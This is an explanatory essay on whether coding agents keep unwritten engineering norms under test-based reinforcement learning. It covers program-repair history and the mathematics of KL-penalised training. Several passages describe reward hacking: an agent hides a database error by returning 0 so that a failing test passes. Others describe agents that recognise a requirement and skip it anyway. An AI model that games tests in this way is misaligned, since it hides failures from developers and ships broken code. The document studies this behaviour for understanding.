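# Whether Coding Agents Inherit the Tacit Engineering Norms That Tests Omit

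## What do programmers expect of code that tests do not check?

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it has finished a programming task. Developers judge much of this work by running tests, which are short programs that call the code and compare what it returns with what it should return. Competent programmers also expect code to follow tacit norms, which are standards that neither the request nor the tests state. For example, a change should be no larger than its purpose requires, an error should stay visible to whoever has to fix it, a page should load in reasonable time, and new code should fit the habits of the project it joins. Language models learn to program from human code, which mostly follows these norms. They then go through a second kind of training that often rewards only passing tests. Programmers and researchers disagree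 about whether models still follow the norms after this training.

### Agents, tests and training

In a coding agent, a program sends the user's request to a model, which replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists a folder. The program runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's agent Codex this way. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a working agent whose central loop takes 18 lines of Python. The model's standing instructions take 33 lines. One of them forbids editing a file that the model has not read, a rule that few human programmers would need in writing. Valente added it after noticing that the model sometimes did this.

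A test suite is the collection of tests for a project or task. When the task is to change existing code, the suite usually has two parts. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass on the new code, so they check the requested behaviour. Others already pass on the old code and should keep passing, so they detect damage to what already worked. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) uses both kinds.

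In pretraining, a model first learns from a very large body of human-written text and code to predict each next fragment from what comes before it. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the software company Cursor followed this order for its agent Composer 2. Cursor took an open model that had already learned from large amounts of code, trained it further to predict code, and then ran reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

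The simplest grader gives a pass/fail reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a teaching example that saves the model's code beside the tests, runs them, and returns 1 if they pass within three seconds and 0 otherwise. Nothing else about the code affects the score. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) describes such a binary reward as typical for code generation, though some developers give partial credit. Mehta and colleagues' reward is the fraction of requested checks that an attempt satisfies, but it falls to zero if the attempt breaks any test of existing behaviour. This reward is more informative on hard tasks, but it still comes entirely from tests.

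### Four patches that pass the same tests

Suppose an online shop has a function that looks up the price of a customer's basket in a database:

```python
def lookup_price(db, items):
    prices = db.get_prices(items)   # one query: {product: price in cents}
    return sum(prices.values())
```

The function has a small bug. `prices` holds one entry per product, so a customer who buys two packets of tea pays for one. The task comes with two tests, which run against a small stand-in database where tea costs 400 cents and jam 300:

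```python
def test_different_items():
    assert lookup_price(test_db, ["tea", "jam"]) == 700

def test_same_item_twice():
    assert lookup_price(test_db, ["tea", "tea"]) == 800
```

The buggy function passes the test with tea and jam. It fails the test with two packets of tea, because it returns 400. A one-line fix to the final line repairs it by adding a price for every item in the basket:

```python
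    return sum(prices[item] for item in items)
```

A rewrite of the whole function passes too:

```python
def lookup_price(database, basket_items):
    if not isinstance(basket_items, list):
        raise TypeError("basket_items must be a list")
    quantities = {}
    for item in basket_items:
        quantities[item] = quantities.get(item, 0) + 1
    unit_prices = database.get_prices(list(quantities))
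    total = 0
    for item, quantity in quantities.items():
        total += unit_prices[item] * quantity
    return total
```

This rewrite breaks the norm of small changes, though some programmers would find it tidy. A reviewer has to read eleven lines to approve a correction that needed one, and could easily miss that the rewrite rejects baskets stored as tuples, which the old function accepted. The rewrite also renames the parameters, so any other code in the shop that passes `items` by name will crash. Researchers use the term "over-editing" for changing more code than a correct fix requires. Real cases can be much larger. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, gave several models a function with a one-line bug, and GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The rewrite and the one-line fix passed the same five tests.

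Another patch corrects the sum and returns 0 on any database error:

```python
    try:
        prices = db.get_prices(items)
    except DatabaseError:
        return 0
    return sum(prices[item] for item in items)
```

The stand-in database never fails, so the tests never reach the line that returns 0. The real database will eventually fail, and the shop will then charge nothing for its goods until somebody notices. The owner will lose money, and an engineer will spend the next day looking for the cause, because the records show orders at a price of zero but no error. Programmers call code fail-fast if it stops visibly when something is wrong, and fail-soft if it carries on, often with a substitute value. Failing soft is reasonable when a thumbnail is missing, since that should not take down a page, but it is not reasonable to substitute a made-up price for a real one.

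The last patch replaces the body of the function with a single line that queries the database once per item:

```python
    return sum(db.get_prices([item])[item] for item in items)
```

The difference is invisible with two items in a stand-in database. But if a real query takes five milliseconds, a wholesale customer with 200 items waits a full second for the queries alone, and the shop eventually pays for a bigger database. The patch breaks the norm of reasonable efficiency, and a pass/fail reward would not penalize it. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a standard correctness reward with no speed term. The patch is also very short, so a reviewer who looked only at the size of the change would approve it.

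### Why test suites leave the norms out

All four changes are plausible patches, meaning that they pass every available test, whether or not they are correct. Tests that tell them apart would not be hard to write. They could count the queries, or disconnect the database and check that an error appears. But somebody has to think of writing them, and there is also a good reason to limit what tests check, since a fair test accepts every solution that behaves as the task requires. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes a method for building training tasks from existing code, in which an agent reviews each check and removes restrictions that the task statement does not support, including those on exact wording and internal structure. This protects correct solutions with an unusual design, but it also means that careful test-writing can make a suite less sensitive to norms about how code is built.

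Some expectations never reach the person writing the tests. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) builds training tasks from pull requests, which are code changes that contributors propose for a project's maintainers to review and merge. The team notes that the intent behind a pull request may depend on offline discussions, old project conventions or the maintainers' expectations, and the written task keeps only part of that.

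Test suites also miss plain mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Such solutions fail on some input that nobody tried, unlike the query-per-item patch, which breaks a norm by being slow but always gives the right answer. *SWE-Gate* (2026) comes closer to measuring the norms by adding a second set of tests for constraints that matter in code review. Of 644 patches from four models that passed the functional tests, 221 failed the constraint tests. So tests can check at least some of what reviewers want once somebody has stated it explicitly.

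### Norms of programming and norms of one project

Keeping changes small and errors visible is good practice in almost any project, but other norms are specific to one project. Engineers ask for both kinds when they write rules for their agents. *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), an analysis of such rules, lists established best practices separately from a project's own procedures and conventions.

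*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines repository-specific norms as the requirements, recommendations and source-code conventions that guide how people implement, test and document changes in a project. Some norms are explicit, such as the rule in the contribution guide of Jinja, a Python library for page templates, that every code change must include a changelog entry. An agent's patch passed 171 functional checks without one. Other norms are implicit, such as a practice in Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the units language models process. Its code repairs certain malformed characters before encoding them, and a comment explains why. An agent added a new encoding path without the repair and passed all 18 checks.

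Agents learn general and local norms from different sources. Thousands of projects share the general norms, so a model can absorb them in pretraining. A local rule may appear in only one project, so an agent has to look for it there. General habits can even mislead an agent. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps catching generic exceptions and logging them in a project whose convention is to convert low-level errors into the project's own typed errors. On many questions there is no general norm. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) uses 16 kinds of choice between two conventions. For each kind, its 40 test projects include some that follow one convention and some that follow the other, so a model's general preference gives no advantage. In the shop, the team might want every failed lookup to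 raise an error named `PriceUnavailable`, which the checkout page can display, and an agent could not work out that name from general norms.

### Three strengths of inheritance

A model can "inherit" a norm in several senses. In the weakest sense, it recognizes violations of the norm. For example, when asked to review the patch that returns 0 on a database error, it identifies the hidden error as a defect. In a stronger sense, it follows the norm unprompted. When asked only to correct the total, it writes something like the one-line fix.

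In the strongest sense, an agent inherits a norm if it keeps to it even when breaking it would help pass the tests. The shop's two tests cannot show whether an agent does this, because all four patches pass them. Suppose a third test checks only that the real checkout page loads, and the grading machine cannot connect to the shop's database. With the one-line fix, the lookup raises an error, so the page does not load and the test fails. The patch that returns 0 lets the page load, and the test passes. A programmer who keeps to the norm reports the missing connection and accepts the failed test. An agent that returns 0 to pass the test is reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way its designers did not intend.

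Evidence that agents inherit a norm in a weaker sense is little evidence that they inherit it in a stronger one. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, raises the possibility that agents recognise an implicit requirement and skip it anyway, since test-based rewards give no credit for untested behaviour. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes similar behaviour even when requirements are stated. Agents consider a design that meets a requirement, then settle on one that does not, for a reason they find acceptable. In the paper's example, the agent failed two of 69 tests this way.

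Commercial products make it hard to observe whether agents follow these norms without being told to. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that states many of them, including following the codebase's conventions, adding no broad error-catching or silent defaults, and looking for an existing helper before writing a new one. If an agent behaves well when given this prompt, the prompt may be the reason. However, the recommendation does not prove that the model would misbehave without it.

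### The two claims

One claim is that models learn the norms from human code. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) summarises the naturalness hypothesis, which is that human-written software is repetitive and predictable enough to model statistically. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) recounts earlier supporting findings that code is more predictable than ordinary text and that buggy code is less predictable than sound code. A model that learns to predict code therefore learns what programmers usually do, including fetching all the prices in one query. On this view, reinforcement learning does limited harm because it mostly teaches a model to choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. The Cursor team cites a growing literature to that effect, although its own training also seemed to widen the range of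 problems the model could solve.

Defenders of this claim can also cite results. Mehta and colleagues trained a model on test results without a term to keep it close to its earlier behaviour, and in the cases they read, it had become better at tracking what must keep working. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) found that when the task's tests determine which code is needed, agents leave about as little unneeded code as developers do.

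The rival claim is that pass/fail training erodes the norms. The grader gives all four of the shop's patches the same score, so the reward does not favour the one-line fix, and training reinforces breaking a norm wherever that makes a pass more likely. The Qwen Team writes that unit tests cover only "a thin layer of intent" and that optimisation widens the gap between what the tests measure and what people want. In October, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) complained that models come out of reinforcement learning "mortally terrified of exceptions", and many programmers recognise the complaint. He also wrote that he did not know what the labs were doing, so his post is good evidence of the habit but weak evidence of its cause. Some labs also reward more than passing tests. Cursor's training includes rewards for coding style, so an agent trained that way does not cleanly test either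 claim.

Much of the dispute is about what happens to a norm when following it does not change the reward. If two patches earn the same score, the score alone gives a model no reason to abandon the better one. Anyone who claims that training erodes these norms therefore has to show either that breaking them often raises the score or that habits drift when nothing rewards them. The answer may differ from norm to norm. For example, hiding an error can turn a failed test into a passed one, but querying the database once per item almost never does.

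## What does learning from human code add to searching for code that passes tests?

Before language models could write useful patches, researchers built programs that repaired bugs by trying changes until the tests passed. These programs had learned almost nothing from human code, so their patches show fairly directly what a search produces when little besides tests guides it. Later repair programs also used tests but learned from human bug fixes as well, so comparing the results of the two kinds of program gives a rough measure of what human code adds.

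### Repair guided by tests alone

The best-known early system was GenProg, which Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues describe in *GenProg*. It takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the bug. It first records which statements the failing test executes, since the fault probably lies among them. It then makes many variants of the program by deleting a suspect statement, inserting a copy of another statement after it, or swapping the two. Every statement it inserts comes from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program which lacks a check in one place probably has the right check in another. GenProg discards variants that do not compile or that pass no tests. It favours those that pass more tests, recombines and mutates them, and repeats the process until a variant passes every test or the time runs out. Finally, it removes any edit that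 the tests do not need, a norm of small changes that the researchers wrote into the system by hand.

One of GenProg's successes was repairing a small web server that accepted whatever length visitors declared for the data they were sending. An attacker could declare a negative length and take over the machine. GenProg found a length check in another function of the server and copied it to the right place. Le Goues and her co-authors also describe a variant that would have survived the attack by ignoring every request. That variant fails only if the tests include one that fetches an ordinary page.

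*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues) reported that, in a larger trial, GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs for eight dollars each. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that figure and found that only 110 were plausible. Most of the others had passed because the test scripts checked too little. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error. Five of the 110 plausible patches were correct, and they fixed two of the 105 bugs.

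Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 plausible patches deleted functionality, with the same effect as removing one statement or block, or inserting one early return or exit. Typically, a test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, and the patch removed the faulty behaviour. Libtiff, for example, had a faulty check for integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for its storage. One test triggered the check when it shouldn't have fired, and no test checked that it caught a real overflow, so the patches removed it. This reopened an old security hole through which a remote attacker could run their own code.

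Another case involves the norm that programs should make errors visible. The web server lighttpd refused to start if its configuration file contained an unknown setting, and the generated patches made it start anyway. Qi and colleagues count this as a possible benefit because the server runs, but an administrator who had misspelled a security setting would probably prefer that it didn't start.

To see how much the elaborate search had contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. If the function returns an integer, Kali tries returning 0 and then −1, which is similar to the shop patch that charges nothing when the database fails. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

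The same tests had been good enough for the projects' own developers, who knew what the software was for and wanted it to work. A developer who sees an overflow check misfire knows not to delete it, even if no test rules that out. Test suites written for such developers rely heavily on their judgement, which GenProg lacked.

*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by GenProg's creators, partly answers this criticism. It argues that requiring a repair to match the developer's own fix is probably too strict. One GenProg repair to the directory server OpenLDAP limited one kind of tag to 127 values, which the developers' fix did not. But OpenLDAP defines only 30 such tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice. Another repair closed a security hole in a web server but also disabled single-character text replacement. The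 share of requests that returned a different result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Deleting a rarely used feature may well be acceptable when an attack is under way and nobody is on call. The libtiff patch is much harder to defend this way. As well as comparing patches with the developer's text, Qi and colleagues wrote a test for every plausible patch they judged wrong, and the patch failed it.

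### Human repairs as a guide

GenProg may have done badly because it had a poor stock of edits, in which case its record is little evidence about the effect of missing human judgement. A rerun by Qi and colleagues partly supports this explanation. With stronger tests, GenProg produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong, and after two more tests were added it produced none. The tests eliminated the wrong patches, but GenProg's search found no correct ones to replace them.

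Richer edits do not solve the problem, however. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, studied systems that could also add conditions, guard a statement or replace a value. They used 69 of the 105 bugs because they found that the other 36 were deliberate changes to what the software did. For 24 of the 69, the richer sets of candidates contained one to four correct patches. Wrong patches that passed the tests typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by as much as a thousand to one. The exception was the PHP interpreter, where the ratio was in the tens and which had about ten times as many tests as any other project. With still more kinds of edit, the systems often found correct patches for fewer bugs, partly because a wrong patch that passes can end the search before a correct one is tried.

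With so many passing patches to choose from, the order in which a system tries them matters a great deal. Long and Rinard, in *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, built a system named Prophet that learns this order from people. They collected 777 human bug fixes from eight open-source projects and described each by a list of features, such as whether the fix adds a condition around a function call, or whether it uses a variable that plays a certain role in the surrounding code. Prophet then gives every candidate patch a score that is proportional to

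```
(1 − β)^r  ×  exp(w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ...)
```

The first factor depends on the patch's location. Here r is the edited statement's rank in a list ordered from most to least suspicious, and β is a constant between 0 and 1, so edits to less suspicious statements score lower. The exponential reflects what the patch does. Each f is 1 if the patch has a given feature and 0 otherwise, and each w is a learned weight. Training picks the weights that maximize the probability of the human fixes among all the candidates. Prophet sorts the candidates by score before running any tests, then tests them from the highest score down.

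A bug in PHP shows how this helps. The interpreter sometimes reported an error when a program checked whether a string had a character at a given position. The correct patch puts a condition in front of the error report. A wrong patch makes the function return early, which also prevents the error report but leaves the function's result unset. This patch still passes all 6,957 tests. Human fixes seldom insert a return just before an assignment, so Prophet strongly penalizes that feature. A weight of −2, for instance, would cut a patch's score to about a seventh. Prophet therefore reaches the correct patch first.

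Long and Rinard ran several versions of the system on the same candidates with the same tests and changed only the order. They counted the bugs for which the first patch to pass was also correct:

| What set the order | First passing patch correct (of 69 bugs) |
|---|---|
| Weights learned from human fixes (Prophet) | 15 |
| Rules that researchers wrote by hand | 11 |
| Suspicion of each statement only | 8 |
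| Random | 7 |

GenProg, which used its own narrower set of edits, correctly fixed one of the 69 bugs. The candidates included a correct patch for only 19 bugs, so Prophet came fairly close to the best any ordering could achieve. For five of the 19, the tests were strong enough that every passing patch was correct. For the other 14, the first passing patch was correct ten times with Prophet and six times with the hand-written rules.

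The numbers are small, and the random-order result comes from a single run, but this is about as clean a comparison as the field offers because the tests and candidate patches stay fixed. The hand-written rules closed half of the gap between random order and Prophet. The rest of the gain came from regularities that the researchers had not put into rules, which is roughly what one would expect if part of programmers' knowledge is tacit. The gain also transferred between projects, since Long and Rinard left a project's own fixes out of the training wherever it supplied both training fixes and test bugs. However, they measured only whether patches were correct, not whether the code was fast or easy to read, so Prophet is evidence only by analogy that coding agents inherit norms about speed and readability.

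Learning from people also had a drawback. One of the 36 deliberate changes removed support for dates with two-digit years. GenProg and Kali both produced the correct patch, because the developers wanted the code deleted. Prophet also generated this patch but ranked it low, because the human fixes Long and Rinard trained it on rarely consist only of deletion.

### What prediction teaches

Pretraining applies the same idea on a far larger scale, without anyone having to list the features. A model reads a file and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, symbol or fragment of code). Training lowers the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token the programmer wrote. This average, the cross-entropy, measures in bits how poorly the model predicts the code, and it doesn't depend on test results.

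Suppose that of 100 programmers who write a function like the shop's price lookup, 80 fetch all the prices in one query and 20 query once per item. A model that predicts them well gives the single query a probability of about 0.8. If it always picks the likelier version, it will always write the efficient one. If it samples from its probabilities, it will write the slow version about one time in five. The model learns this preference without any label marking one version as better, and the strength of the preference depends on how common the practice is in the training code.

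*On the Naturalness of Software* (Hindle, Barr and colleagues, 2012) measured how much regularity there is to learn in code, using n-gram models, which predict each token from the few before it. English text had a little under eight bits of uncertainty per token, equivalent to choosing among nearly 256 equally likely tokens. Java code in some cases had less than two bits, equivalent to choosing among fewer than four.

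Java's rigid grammar alone doesn't explain this predictability. Hindle and colleagues trained a model on each of ten Java projects and tested it on the other nine. All ten shared the same grammar, yet every project was easier to predict from its own code than from another project's. Each had its own vocabulary and its own ways of writing loops and calling functions, and a project of about 62,000 lines was enough for a model to learn them. Prediction can therefore capture local conventions as well as general ones, provided the model has enough of the project's code. An agent that has read the surrounding files gets some of that information from its context.

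Predictable code tends to be better code, though not always. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2016) examined 7,139 bug fixes in ten Java projects. Faulty lines were less predictable than sound ones and became more predictable once fixed. Inspecting the least predictable lines first found bugs with about as little inspection effort as using two well-known bug-finding tools. The effect was weaker for bugs that took longer to fix. Mistakes that survive in a project tend to look more like normal code, so imitating normal code gives a model less help in avoiding them.

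Maintainers' decisions correlate with the same statistic to some extent. In *Will they like this?*, Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015) compared accepted and rejected contributions and found that the rejected code was significantly less similar to the rest of the project, as measured by a language model. Less similar contributions also tended to receive more thorough review, and contributors conformed more as they gained experience. This doesn't prove that maintainers reject code because it looks unfamiliar, since newcomers may write code that is both unfamiliar and weaker. But the correlation is nearly enough for the inheritance argument, because a model that has learned to write typical code for a project will, on average, write code closer to what its maintainers accept.

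This is the strongest argument for inheritance through pretraining. Many patches pass the tests, and a model that learns to predict human code learns something about which of them people would choose, without anyone having to state it. But reinforcement learning uses the test results to change the model that suggests patches, whereas Prophet's weights stayed fixed while the tests filtered its suggestions.

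### The bad habits that come with the good

A model that learns common practice also learns common mistakes. In a classic 2021 study, researchers prompted GitHub Copilot, then a new code-completion tool, with situations in which programmers often introduce serious security weaknesses. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable, according to a review of research on generated code quality in Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). The model behind Copilot had learned by predicting public code, so pass/fail training is unlikely to be the cause. The figure is old and doesn't estimate the rate in everyday programming, because the researchers deliberately chose risky situations. Kadam's own tests of thirteen current models found that security improves as models become more capable.

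Kadam also describes a study by Asare and colleagues that bears more directly on inheritance. They had Copilot continue C and C++ programs from the points where human developers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the vulnerable code more often than the later fix, but did so less consistently than a human developer would. The model seems to have picked up the tendency to make the mistake at that point, but more weakly, perhaps because its training data also included code by many programmers who had avoided it.

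The replay also illustrates a risk of predicting code from what came before it. Carelessness in human code clusters by author and project, so the most likely continuation of a careless file is also careless. A model that can pick up a project's naming style from context will also pick up its practice of swallowing errors. An agent working in a badly kept codebase may therefore follow the bad local example even if it learned the better norm in pretraining. A conscientious new colleague might do the same for consistency, but would probably report the problem.

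Published code is also weak teaching material because it mostly lacks the reasons behind it. Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues, in *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development*, surveyed 749 people who decide which pull requests their projects merge. About 80% used pull requests for code review, and half used them to discuss new features. The merged file shows only the outcome of those discussions. Suppose a reviewer at the shop once made a colleague remove a line that returned 0 when the database failed. The file now contains a function with no error handling around the query, and nothing in it shows whether that was deliberate or an oversight. Some review discussions are public, and a model may have been trained on them too, but usually separately from the code they shaped.

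Missing reasons matter most when the right practice depends on the situation. For example, a program can reasonably continue when a thumbnail fails to load, but not when a price does. A model trained to predict code can learn this distinction if the surrounding names and comments reveal it. If the reason was an incident two years ago that nobody wrote down, the model has only the code's structure to learn from.

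*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) cites earlier work on more than four million Python functions from GitHub, which found that removing low-quality functions from the training data improved the generated code. This supports the idea that models learn bad practices as well as good ones from human code, since bad examples would do no harm if models did not learn from them.

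### Separating pretraining from later training

Models' faults differ noticeably from human faults, which suggests that models don't simply reproduce human practice. Cotroneo and colleagues compared human functions from more than 17,000 GitHub projects with code from ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder, using over 500,000 Python and Java samples in total. The human code was more complex and had more maintainability problems, including improper exception handling. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, with more unused constructs, leftover debugging code and high-risk vulnerabilities. The models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than the developers in Python and about 22,000 more in Java.

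So the models inherit only some of these norms, at best. Some of the difference between human and model code may come from prediction itself, which favours typical code over unusual code. Some surely comes from the task, because each model wrote a function from a short description of it, while the human versions were developed inside real projects. Later training may account for the rest. Cotroneo and colleagues compared human code with code from finished models, so their data can't show how much each cause contributed.

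The same uncertainty applies to the complaint that models write too much code. Kadam suggests that two aspects of later training may contribute. Rewards based on human ratings tend to favour longer answers, and one common reinforcement-learning method has a bias that lengthens responses. Both findings concern response length in general, and Kadam notes that neither study looked at code quality directly.

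To isolate what pretraining contributes, researchers would have to save a copy of a model before reinforcement learning, give that copy and the final model the same tasks, and score their adherence to each norm separately from their test results. A fair comparison is difficult because a model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably carry out requests. It may need the task as a half-written file, while the trained agent works from an instruction and a set of tools. If the two then handle errors differently, some of that difference may be due to the prompts.

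## What should training on pass/fail rewards do to norms the tests ignore?

Theory partly answers the question even without that experiment. In the best case, reinforcement learning removes failing patches and leaves the model's preferences among passing patches unchanged, as the tests did with Prophet's candidates. This requires that the model can learn which patches pass and that something keeps it close to its starting point. If either condition fails, a habit can become dominant or disappear even though the reward doesn't depend on it.

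### The best case: tests as a filter

Let p0(y) be the probability that the starting model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, writes output y for a given task. Let p(y) be the same probability after training. Developers often train the model to maximize the average reward minus a KL penalty, which charges it for moving away from the starting model:

```
average of r(y)  −  β × KL(p, p0)

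KL(p, p0) = sum over all y of  p(y) × log( p(y) / p0(y) )
```

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, and β sets how strongly moving away from the starting model is penalized (it is unrelated to the β in Prophet's formula). The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every output the same probability. It grows when the trained model often produces outputs that the starting model rarely produced.

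*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible p. Probabilities must sum to 1, so raising one output's probability means lowering another's. At the maximum no such exchange helps, which means that a little extra probability adds the same amount to the total whichever output receives it. That amount is the derivative of the objective with respect to p(y), so:

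```
r(y) − β × ( log( p(y) / p0(y) ) + 1 )  =  the same constant for every y
```

Rearranging gives log p(y) = log p0(y) + r(y)/β + another constant. Taking exponentials then gives the result:

```
p(y) = p0(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z
```

Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1, so the new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The starting model is the prior belief, and the reward supplies the evidence. On this reading, whatever a model learned from human code remains in place and training only updates it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for whole trajectories, so it also covers the steps by which an agent reaches its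 patch, such as which files it reads first.

With a pass/fail reward, r(y) is 1 or 0. Training multiplies the probability of every passing patch by exp(1/β) and that of every failing patch by exp(0) = 1, then divides them all by Z. Two passing patches get the same multiplier, so if one was four times as likely as the other before training, it still is afterwards.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 patches from the starting model pass, and that 24 of those 30 are small. If β is about 0.33, exp(1/β) is about 21. The passing patches' combined weight rises from 30 to 630, while the failing patches keep their weight of 70. So 630 out of 700 patches now pass, or 90%:

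| Kind of patch | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, small | 24% | 72% |
| Passes, large | 6% | 18% |
| Fails | 70% | 10% |

The pass rate has tripled, and 80% of passing patches are small, as before. The share of small patches among all patches can still change because fewer patches fail. If half of the failing patches were small, for example, that share would rise from 59% to 77%.

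As β gets smaller, failing patches become less likely, and the optimum approaches the starting model with its failing outputs removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls this the filtered model. Of all the models that always pass, it is the closest to the starting model in KL divergence. It also keeps the starting model's faults that the tests miss. If a fifth of the starting model's passing patches were needlessly large, a fifth of the filtered model's patches will be too.

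### How one habit can take over

The filter works on one task at a time, but developers train a model on some tasks so that it can do others. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions swallow errors, like the shop patch that returns 0. Weak tests can reward this, so suppose these solutions pass 40% of the time and the rest pass 25%. Out of 100 solutions, 8 that swallow errors and 20 others would pass, so the share that swallow errors would rise from 20% of all solutions to 28.6% of passing ones.

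Even a perfect filter therefore makes this habit more common, but only once, because a model that writes only passing solutions leaves nothing to filter out.

On a new task, however, the model may be unable to tell which of its solutions will pass. A style is easier to learn because it looks much the same from one task to the next. Suppose that the model learns only the style. It now swallows errors 28.6% of the time, but those solutions still pass at a rate of 40% and the others at 25%, so the next round of training selects for the habit again. Each round multiplies the odds of swallowing errors by 40/25, or 1.6. The odds start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and after n rounds they are 0.25 × 1.6ⁿ:

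| Rounds | Solutions that swallow errors | Solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 28% |
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 51% | 33% |
| 5 | 72% | 36% |
| 10 | 96% | 39% |

After ten rounds, the norm of keeping errors visible has almost disappeared. The pass rate has risen by 11 percentage points, and a benchmark that counts only passes would show steady progress.

The calculation uses invented numbers and strong assumptions. It assumes that each round copies the mix of styles among passing solutions exactly, both pass rates stay fixed, the model learns nothing except style, and there is no KL penalty to limit how far it changes. A real model also gets better at the tasks, which slows the spread of the style. If the two pass rates were 90% and 85%, each round would multiply the odds by only about 1.06, and ten rounds would bring the share to 31%. The speed of the spread depends on the ratio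 of the pass rates, and a shortcut can change that ratio most when honest attempts usually fail. A habit like this should therefore spread fastest on tasks that are hard for the model.

Something similar happens in experiments on mathematics. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and their co-authors (2025) trained models from scratch on known mixtures of data and then applied reinforcement learning. The models consistently converged on one dominant kind of output, which amplified a pattern already in the pretraining data. Models of different sizes converged on different kinds, even when trained on the same mixture. So it may be hard to predict from the training data alone which of several styles will dominate.

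### How much a KL penalty protects

A KL penalty can stop the habit of swallowing errors before it takes over completely. In the example, a solution that swallows errors earns 0.15 more reward on average than one that doesn't. If the model can change only its style, the formula for the optimum applies to the two styles, and the optimal odds of swallowing errors are 0.25 × exp(0.15/β). With β at 0.33, the share of solutions that swallow errors stops rising at 28%, about the same as after one round of filtering. It stops at 53% with β at 0.1 and at 97% with β at 0.03.

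*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves a more general result of this kind. When a model is trained in repeated rounds with 0/1 rewards and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its pass rate converges, under mild assumptions, to a fixed value above the starting model's. The effects of repeated rounds therefore need not compound indefinitely, but where they level off depends on β, the strength of the penalty.

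Developers have a reason to lower β in the situation where the penalty is most useful. With β at 0.33, the model that can learn only style passes 29% of the time. If its developers reduce the penalty to raise that rate, all of the gain comes from swallowing more errors. Dymetman argues more broadly that when training cannot produce a model that matches the filtered model, lowering β tends to push the result towards a few outputs that reliably pass and away from the filtered model's proportions.

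A toy case in the same paper has five possible outputs, three of which pass. One candidate model passes 93% of the time and keeps the starting model's proportions among the passing outputs. Another passes 98% of the time but produces the same output in 88% of its attempts. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second candidate scores higher because its five-percentage-point advantage in pass rate outweighs almost any loss of variety.

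*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why some developers leave the penalty out. When the reward comes from a second model trained to imitate human ratings, its scores are reliable only for outputs like those it learned from, so the penalty keeps training within that range. A fixed rule that checks the answer doesn't have this limit, so it doesn't need the penalty for that purpose. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the starting model alongside the new one.

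This reasoning is sound for a mathematics problem, where a checker can verify the final number however the model reached it. It is weaker for code, because a test suite, too, is reliable only for the kinds of program its writers had in mind. GenProg produced patches of other kinds, and most of those that passed the tests were wrong.

Without the penalty, all models that always pass get the same score, and Dymetman describes the objective as completely flat over them. A model that always queries the shop's database once per item scores the same as one that keeps the starting model's preference for a single query. Korbak and colleagues warn that maximizing reward alone makes a model's outputs collapse into a small set, and they cite code generation as one area where researchers have observed this. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes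 the collapse to the objective itself, so a KL penalty opposes it without removing the cause and needs careful tuning.

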